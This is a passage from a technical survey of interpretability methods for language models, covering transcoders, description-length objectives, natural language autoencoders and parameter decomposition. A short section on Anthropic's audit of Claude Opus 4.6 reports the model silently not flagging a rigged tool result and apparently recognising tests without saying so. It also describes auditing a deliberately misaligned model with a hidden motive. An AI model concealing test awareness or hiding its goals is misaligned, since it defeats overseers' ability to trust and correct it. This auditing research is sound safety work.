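The constant α is reset for each batch so that the two terms are equal in size. This keeps the loss on the same scale as before, so the existing sparsity penalty does not need retuning.

The fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in prediction loss. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160. It did worse at k = 20, where it had not yet converged.

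Other corrections that need little compute gave similar benefits. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the autoencoder fixed and adjusts the language model, so the latents no longer describe exactly the original model. Karvonen found that combining such corrections with the fine-tune added very little. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder, which can change its weights in only two independent directions, gave more than half of the benefit.

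These results weaken one argument for end-to-end training. Braun and colleagues took its advantage as evidence that ordinary autoencoders use latents to represent unimportant directions. If a tiny correction recovers much of that advantage, many of the ordinary autoencoders' latents were probably suitable already, and much of the harm came from a simple error shared by many reconstructions. The results at k = 20 suggest that the objective may matter more when very few latents can be active.

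Better predictions also did not consistently make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU autoencoders got better at detecting labelled concepts and at changing one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing others. But they got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Transcoders

End-to-end training keeps the autoencoder's input and changes the target. A transcoder changes the target in another way, by reading the input of a component, usually an MLP, and predicting its output. If x is the MLP's input and y its output, the prediction is

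ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². All directions of the output still count equally. The difference is that the latents have to explain how the MLP turns its input into its output, whereas an autoencoder on the same output only has to compress it.

This is useful for tracing circuits. Each row of W_enc shows which input directions activate a latent, and the matching atom shows what the latent adds to the residual stream. If we ignore the model's normalisation steps, the dot product of an earlier latent's atom with a later latent's encoder row therefore gives the strength of their direct connection, which is the same for every text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders this way on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 latents per layer. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one MLP and help predict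 the outputs of all later ones. Decomposing the model's weights is another way to study its computation, and it does not require learning a dictionary of activations.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two methods on MLPs, using the same data and numbers of latents. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a term W_skip x to the prediction, so that the latents need not reproduce the part of the MLP that is simply linear. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge which texts would activate the latent. With k = 32, the results were:

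| Model | Detection score, autoencoder | Detection score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A plain transcoder on Pythia-160M was also easier to describe than the autoencoder, at 78.7 per cent, but it increased the prediction loss slightly more, by 1.23 per cent. The better predictions therefore came from the skip connection, which is a dense matrix with no sparse latents, so some of the improvement comes from moving part of the computation out of the interpretable dictionary. Transcoders absorbed features about as often as autoencoders did and performed similarly when classifiers used only a few latents.

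A description score cannot show whether a latent matches something in the model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a language model designed to have known units. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only the eight strongest active on any token, so each MLP output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8.

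The transcoder's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the nearest true vectors, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. Its normalised error was also lower, at 0.010 against 0.038, although the autoencoder was given the output it had to reconstruct. The autoencoder failed to recover the correct dictionary even though it could represent that dictionary and the data fit the assumptions of sparse coding exactly.

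Korznikov and colleagues conclude that reproducing a computation constrains the latents more than reconstructing its result does. The limits of one-pass encoders could also explain the transcoder's lead. The MLP finds its active neurons with one matrix multiplication and a TopK step, and a transcoder can copy this exactly. An autoencoder has to infer the same eight neurons from a sum of overlapping vectors in 256 dimensions, which O'Neill and colleagues proved a single pass cannot always do. The transcoder kept its lead with other values of k and with BatchTopK, but those variants still find their latents in much the same way as the MLP, so these results don't rule out the second explanation.

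The outputs may well contain enough information for a better method. By the earlier estimate of k·ln(n/k), recovering 8 active vectors out of 8,192 takes about 55 dimensions, or 110 with the constant of 2 seen in simulations. Running a solver such as ConSDL on the same outputs would help show whether the autoencoder's objective or its encoder was at fault. It is also unclear how large the difference would be in other models, because this one was small and trained on a narrow range of text.

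### Reweighting the coordinates

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose weights that depend on interference between features instead of effects on the output. Their theory assumes that an activation is exactly x = Da, where the columns of D are the true feature directions and a lists their true strengths. There are more features than dimensions, and each feature is present independently with the same probability. The autoencoder has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder.

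If the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary D minimises the reconstruction error, but its code z = ReLU(DᵀDa) generally differs from the true feature strengths a. For example, if the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature's strength in the code is a fifth of its true value, and the third's is zero. Cui and colleagues prove that the optimal autoencoder recovers all the strengths when features are so rare that two are almost never active at once.

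To see what weighting could change, let e = a − z be the error in the strengths. The autoencoder measures ‖De‖² = eᵀDᵀDe, while the ideal loss would be ‖e‖². Cui and colleagues give each coordinate i of the activation a weight γ_i and minimise

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖², with Γ = diag(γ_1, …, γ_m)

Weighting the coordinates replaces DᵀD with DᵀΓ²D, to bring the matrix closer to the identity. The theory suggests weights near 1 for coordinates with little interference and smaller weights for those with more. Since D is unknown, Cui and colleagues use each coordinate's variance, s_i, as a proxy for low interference and set γ_i = s_i^α.

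When features outnumber dimensions, no choice of weights can make DᵀΓ²D equal the identity, because its rank is at most m, the number of dimensions. In the example with opposite directions, the reconstruction is perfect, so the weighted error is zero for any weights. The activation contains only the difference between the second and third strengths, so the encoder cannot recover both from the activation alone, whatever the training objective.

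The recovery theorem's assumptions are also restrictive. No two feature directions can have a positive overlap, which limits m dimensions to at most 2m non-zero directions. Dictionaries are often much wider than 2m. Shi and colleagues point out that such results identify failures within a specified model and do not show that every trained dictionary has them.

Weighting with α = 1 raised the score for how well language models could describe the latents on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points (3.8 on average). This gain is consistent but only weakly supports the theory. In the residual stream, rotating the axes would change each coordinate's variance, and therefore the weights, without changing the model's computation. Squared error also already emphasizes high-variance coordinates, and the weights increase that emphasis. For a baseline that always predicts the average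 activation, doubling a coordinate's variance doubles its contribution to the ordinary error and multiplies its contribution to the weighted error by eight when α = 1. The higher scores could therefore come from concentrating on the most variable parts of the activation, whether or not those parts have the least interference.

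## Replacing the sparsity penalty: description length, decoder-free training and text

Reweighting the errors doesn't change the sparsity term. Nearly all the methods so far measure the simplicity of a code by the number of active latents or, as a substitute, the sum of their strengths. By that count, a code with 30 active latents is equally simple whether the dictionary has a thousand atoms or a billion. To get a compact, readable description of each activation without this measure, some researchers have proposed counting bits, training latents to compete for inputs without a decoder, and writing the description in English.

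### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a code as a message that lets a receiver rebuild an activation to within a given error. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strong each one is, and the description length is the number of bits this takes. The best autoencoder is the one with the shortest description length among those that meet the error target. The sender must also transmit the decoder, but only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per activation on a large dataset.

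If k of n latents are active, there are (n choose k) possible sets of active latents, and naming one of them takes about log₂(n choose k) bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper bound, with log₂ n bits to name each active latent and B bits for its strength:

description length ≤ k(B + log₂ n)

For a public GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Counting the possible sets of active latents with (n choose k) lowers this to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the latents does not matter. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. This comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because its reconstruction loses 7 per cent of the variance.

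Doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent, or 65 bits per token in this example. The wider dictionary gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same error with about 62 active latents or fewer. Judged by L0, it would win with any reduction at all. The extreme case is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. Naming the active latent then takes 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006, which is longer than the ordinary autoencoder's description. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits of precision where their formula adds them.)

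The bits needed to specify which latents are active also limit feature splitting. Suppose r narrower latents replace one broad latent, and exactly one of them is active wherever the broad one was. L0 stays the same, but if the new latents are equally common, each use takes log₂ r more bits to specify which one is active. The split is worthwhile only if the better fit saves at least that many bits elsewhere. As with the atoms spaced around a circle, each further doubling of r improves the fit less but still adds one bit per use.

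This limits splitting but does not always prevent it. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. If each feature is present on 10 per cent of tokens, and the cost of each latent is the entropy of its on–off pattern, the results are:

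| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0. Its description is shorter only when A and B often occur together, and a latent for the combination may then be reasonable.

Absorption is a harder case because description length rewards it, as L0 does, when each latent is coded separately. In the earlier example, "starts with S" was present on 30 per cent of tokens and "short" on 10 per cent. Coding the latents separately takes 1.35 bits per token for the faithful dictionary and 1.19 for the absorbing one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that sends the child's state only when the parent is active, which takes 1.16 bits, the shortest of the three. Counting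 bits therefore favours the right structure only if the code can express it.

A short message can be unreadable, as compressed files are. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, under which a person must be able to understand each latent separately and combine the explanations. Linear decoders and trees of latents both meet this requirement.

Their experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different widths and sparsities to the same error and compared the description lengths. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned almost whole digits, while narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description was in between, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are easy to recognise as the right features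 for digits, but there is no comparably obvious answer for language models. They also used description length only to choose among trained autoencoders, and training a whole set of them for a large language model would take a lot of compute.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a similar penalty to the training objective. Besides the squared error and an L1 penalty, its loss includes the largest strength each atom reaches on any input, so using an atom at all raises the loss. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare groups of atoms with single atoms on activations from DINOv3, a vision model. The grouped dictionaries needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and groups of two to four atoms did best. Comparing them by L0 would have been unfair, because one active group contains several numbers.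 Researchers can also apply description length to a model's weights instead of its activations.

No compression measure guarantees that latents correspond to single features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) examines a toy dictionary with two latents for three perpendicular features. The latents can represent features 2 and 3 and ignore feature 1, or the latent for feature 2 can instead represent a combination of features 1 and 2. With up to two latents active, the combination gives a lower error whenever feature 1 is present on more than half of the inputs that contain feature 2. Mixing is then the best choice for a dictionary of that width. As in the experiments of Chanin and colleagues on mixed latents, the cause is a dictionary too narrow for all the features.

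### Training without a decoder

Reconstruction is only a means to useful latents, and *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) argues that training can do without it. In this account, reconstruction matters mainly for two side effects. It prevents collapse, because a latent that never activates leaves an error for training to reduce. Together with the L1 penalty, it also prevents redundancy, because a second copy of a latent increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

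Both effects are weaker than this suggests. Reconstruction error cannot revive a dead latent, since it gives the latent no gradient. The L1 penalty does not discourage exact copies, since two identical atoms with strengths of 1 incur the same penalty as one with a strength of 2. Choi and colleagues found thousands of duplicates when they used FISTA alone, which is consistent with this. If anything, these failures strengthen the case for adding explicit terms.

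Oursland's model is an encoder alone, d = ReLU(Wx + b). Its outputs are distances, so zero means that a latent matches the input perfectly. The loss is

L = −ln Σ_j exp(−d_j) − λ_v Σ_j ln Var(d_j) + λ_c ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

The first term is low when at least one latent is close to the input. Its derivative with respect to d_j is exp(−d_j) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all latents, which is the latent's share of responsibility for the input. For distances of 0, 1 and 3, the shares are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Gradient descent therefore pulls each latent towards an input in proportion to the latent's share. Expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting a mixture of clusters, weights its updates in the same way.

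The other two terms replace the decoder. The variance term prevents collapse because it grows without limit as any latent's output becomes constant. The correlation term penalises latents whose outputs rise and fall together, which prevents redundancy. In a mixture of Gaussian clusters, the determinant of each cluster's covariance matrix similarly stops the cluster from shrinking to a point.

Oursland trained versions of the model with 64 latents on MNIST:

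| Terms in the loss | Dead latents | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| First term only | 64 of 64 | – |
| First term and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| All three | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and correlation only | 0 | 28 |

The two added terms work as intended, and equally well without the first term. A linear classifier identified digits from the full model's outputs with 93.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.3 per cent for an untuned L1 autoencoder and about 92 per cent for the raw pixels. The L1 autoencoder reconstructed the images much better, though. Most of the decoder-free latents looked like whole digits, whereas the dictionary with the shortest description in the other MNIST study had learned strokes.

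Oursland also reports that the model is sparser, with 17 non-zero outputs per image instead of 32. But zero means a match in this model, so about 47 of the 64 latents match a typical image perfectly, far more than the few latents a sparse explanation would use. The measured entropy of responsibility is consistent with this count, since its value of 3.85 equals that of an even split among 47 latents.

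Training with different optimisers produced final losses from −520 to −1,420 with almost no difference in classification accuracy, and Oursland does not explain why. A likely reason is that scaling up the weights and offsets can keep lowering the loss without changing what the latents detect. Doubling them all quadruples every variance, which lowers the loss by about 89 when λ_v is 1. The correlations do not change, and the first term hardly changes on images that some latent matches perfectly.

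Nobody has shown that the method works on language model activations. The model had 64 latents for 784 pixels, so it did not have to handle superposition. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would have a correlation matrix with 268 million entries, which training would have to estimate from batches. The correlation term would also penalise two correct latents if the properties they represent occur together, as court citations and legal text do.

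### Text as the code

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with a short passage of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built one from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final activation into a reconstruction of the original.

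Both copies train to minimise the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, after scaling activations to length one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser uses reinforcement learning, which makes sampled descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the text to make sense, and in early runs the text was sometimes garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's predictions of what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the verbaliser close to its starting behaviour. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance before reinforcement learning and 60 to 80 per cent after it.

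Descriptions could be up to about 500 tokens long. That many arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's could carry about 7,800 bits, so the length limit alone would not prevent a hidden code. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

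The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models tested, though some gains were small. On classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. Editing descriptions also gave causal evidence. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme before the model had begun the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

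### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it, as though the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The auditors then suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of its circuits supported this.

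The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that descriptions showed such signs on 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. No one can check directly what the model believed, but the rate rose or fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test. More realistic prompts never raised the rate. The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because a transcript counted if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign.

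In a separate exercise, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic data did not reliably help. But the verbaliser was a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation.

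### When the text goes beyond the activation

Descriptions often contain false details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, claims about a passage's theme were correct 64 per cent of the time, but claims about specific details were correct only 24 per cent of the time. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other methods.

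Zhang and Turner tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another that started from statements Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the usual autoencoder explained 70 per cent of the variance and the other explained 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the latter's claims were still false. Even in the usual autoencoder, the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. When they added praise of Carthage to the starting descriptions, training removed nearly all of it. Training for reconstruction therefore removes words that carry no information about the activation, but it does not remove false claims that carry such information.

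Much of that information may concern the last token, which even the false descriptions usually quoted correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions, which is about the last token, explained 67 per cent of the variance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

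Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same combination in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the descriptions' claims. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, which can encode things absent from the text, such as a planned rhyme. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, such claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat for Claude.

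They attribute part of the problem to squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero, as it was without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, as "horizontal" does. On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 to 61 per cent, while the descriptions stayed about as useful.

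A true description may also reveal nothing about the model beyond its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested earlier methods of describing activations and found that a language model given only the input text did as well or better on their feature-extraction tasks. A better test uses information that the input does not contain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models.

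## Decomposing weights or reading neurons instead of learning a dictionary

Some researchers suspect that dictionaries, like verbal descriptions, can be accurate and still show little beyond the input text. Because a dictionary is fitted to activations, it may capture structure in the text but miss how the model computes. These researchers prefer to study the model's weights or MLP neurons directly.

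### Structure in the text

Most properties of text are rare. Activations retain a lot of information about the text, so tokens that share a rare property, such as being part of a court citation, tend to have activations with a shared component. This can happen even if no later layer uses the property as a unit. The usual autoencoder loss rewards a latent for the shared component either way. A clean latent for court citations therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model computes with it.

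Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. With requests for 1,000 different animals, a dictionary of 1,000 latents could give each animal its own latent and reconstruct every activation with an L0 of 1. A dictionary with one latent per number would often need dozens at once, so a sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of animals. But the later layers have no unit for "giraffe", and they would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers to suit one, even though the dictionary has no unicorn latent. Steering would not reveal that the animal latents aren't the model's own units, because turning up the giraffe latent moves all fifty numbers towards a giraffe's.

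Defenders of dictionaries reply that a language model is not much like this. It has a huge number of jobs and does only a few on any token. A full list of variables for every job would be far longer than the activation and would waste most of its capacity on combinations that never occur, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb. The model's own variables should therefore be sparse across jobs, even if many are active together within one job. A dictionary of limited width also cannot spare 1,000 latents for animals when every other job needs some, though this protection weakens as dictionaries get wider. Predicting text also rewards a model for learning the correlations in text, so the model will often share the structure of the data. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026)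 defends combining superposition with sparse coding, with behavioural tasks to check whether the extracted features match human concepts.

One way to separate the two kinds of structure is to train an autoencoder on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In an early test on the MLPs of Pythia-70M, the best latents from the randomised model responded to single tokens such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, with no visible pattern. Latents from the trained model looked much better, which supports the defenders. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) counts sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced evidence of social emotions in a dead fish.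 Without a random-weights control, a readable latent is weak evidence about a model.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem by looking for mechanisms in the weights. If θ is the list of all the model's weights, the aim is to write it as a sum of components:

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

Any list of numbers can be split in endless ways, so the method needs criteria for a good split. The toy network that compressed five features into two numbers suggests some criteria. Its compressing matrix has two rows and five columns, and a natural split has five components, each keeping one column and setting the others to zero. When only the third feature is present, the other four components multiply zeros, so deleting them doesn't change the output. The matrix has rank two, so standard methods such as singular value decomposition would return at most two components,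 each usually mixing several features.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced in 2025, turned these criteria into a loss. Lee Sharkey, who had co-written Conjecture's 2022 report on autoencoders, was another of its inventors. He discusses its three aims of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). In outline, the loss is

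L = ‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖² + α · D(f(x; θ), f(x; Σ_active P_c)) + β · complexity

The first term makes the components sum to the original weights. In the second term, D measures how much the model's output on input x changes when the model runs on only the active components. APD chooses the active components by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output, then keeping the few that contribute most. The third term penalises active components of high rank, because a component that uses fewer independent directions is simpler.

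Every APD component is as large as the whole model, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. APD also uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, but gradients describe the effect of small changes, and deleting a component can be a large one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed both the components and the importance estimates. It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form u vᵀ, each of which reads one direction v of the input and writes to one direction u of the output. A small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. If a subcomponent has g = 0, the output must therefore stay the same however much that subcomponent is scaled down. A separate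 penalty keeps the values of g low.

These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that operate on features in superposition, need several dimensions, or do not correspond to single neurons, attention heads or layers. They also found the induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a small transformer trained on an artificial version of that task.

### A whole language model

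Random deletion can miss errors that cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting one shifts the output by 3. Scaling each by its own random strength between 0 and 1 shifts it by only 1 on average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary, which searches for the permitted strengths that change the output most. Its method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

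VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. If F_c is the total importance of subcomponent c over a batch (with each value of g raised to a power p), the added term is proportional to

Σ_c F_c · log₂(1 + F_c)

Suppose one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each on 100 tokens. Splitting the jobs between two subcomponents leaves the total importance at 200, but it lowers the new term from about 1,530 to 1,332, so the new term favours separation.

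The requirement on the weights prevents the usual kind of feature splitting, though this pressure might seem to encourage it. An autoencoder can replace a broad latent with two narrow ones, each with a full copy of its direction. Two full copies of a weight component would double its effect whenever both were switched on, and VPD tests such combinations. If the component were instead split into two halves, both would be needed wherever the original was. Consistent with this, Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting with VPD than in transcoders.

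They applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices apart from the embeddings into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. The last column below shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss:

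| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, at random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scored 10 per cent on this measure while replacing a single layer, so 12 per cent for a whole model is a good result, although the models differ too much for a strict comparison.

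VPD was only partly robust to its adversary, which searches for damaging subcomponent strengths. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions were ruined. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the result shows that many subcomponents marked as unimportant still matter in some combinations.

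VPD damaged predictions less than transcoders did at equal sparsity, under three ways of counting active units. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD was trained to preserve the final output. When the objectives were matched, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it was less prone to overfitting its training objective. VPD has a clearer advantage on attention layers, which have been hard to decompose with dictionary methods. Many of its attention subcomponents span several heads.

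Some subcomponents had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it. According to a discussion under the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token. The animal-drawing model has this structure, since it uses the same fifty numbers for every drawing. VPD might therefore fail to separate the circuits in this model, which is the case that makes autoencoders look bad.

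### Larger models

The announcement, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale. Later results make that look optimistic. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single weight matrices from three pretrained models, the largest being Qwen3-8B. They compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which brings the dictionary back. One sparse code both reconstructs the residual stream, as in an autoencoder, and decides which weight components are on:

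ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_cᵀ x) u_c

Here g_c is 1 if latent c is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared error in the matrix's output y as well as the error in the residual stream. This gives each component a local target, whereas VPD learns from changes in the model's final output.

To test interpretability, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time:

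| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also tried to change a chosen feature, identified with a separately trained autoencoder, by removing components from the weights. On Qwen3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random removals, while VPD's were no better than random.

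Cao and colleagues trained VPD themselves, so poor tuning may explain part of its low scores. ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements: that the components sum to the weights, and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination. Since ASPD's components switch on and off with an activation dictionary, the objection about structure in the data partly applies to it too. The largest model Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components across 72 matrices. Removing a pair of components in one of its attention heads largely suppressed a known attention pattern, so at least some components have the effects their descriptions imply.

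### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The four-layer model that VPD decomposed has 12,288 MLP neurons, but fewer than 10,000 subcomponents in use, including those in attention. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites the low number of MLP subcomponents as one reason to think MLPs do not store more features than they have neurons. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference.

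Neurons already form a kind of dictionary. Each one multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the output vectors act as atoms and the activations as a code. Gemma 2 2B has 104 such vectors for each dimension of its residual stream, so the stream could have superposition even if every neuron responded to only one thing. Neurons can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen, one of which is that the model's features are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons.

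*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published by Arora, Wu and colleagues in January 2026, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents for tracing circuits. About 100 neurons controlled whether a verb agreed with its subject. In October, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, now thinks the field misread them. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that seemed to hide a car feature in a well-known circuit in the vision model Inception-v1. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were readable at first, but 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

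For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in many current models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata judged each sign, or pole, separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures came from a function that had broadened during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

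These percentages are hard to compare with the low scores of 2023. Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the percentages, because a neuron with unrelated jobs for its two signs then counts as two units with one job each.

### Testing what neurons do

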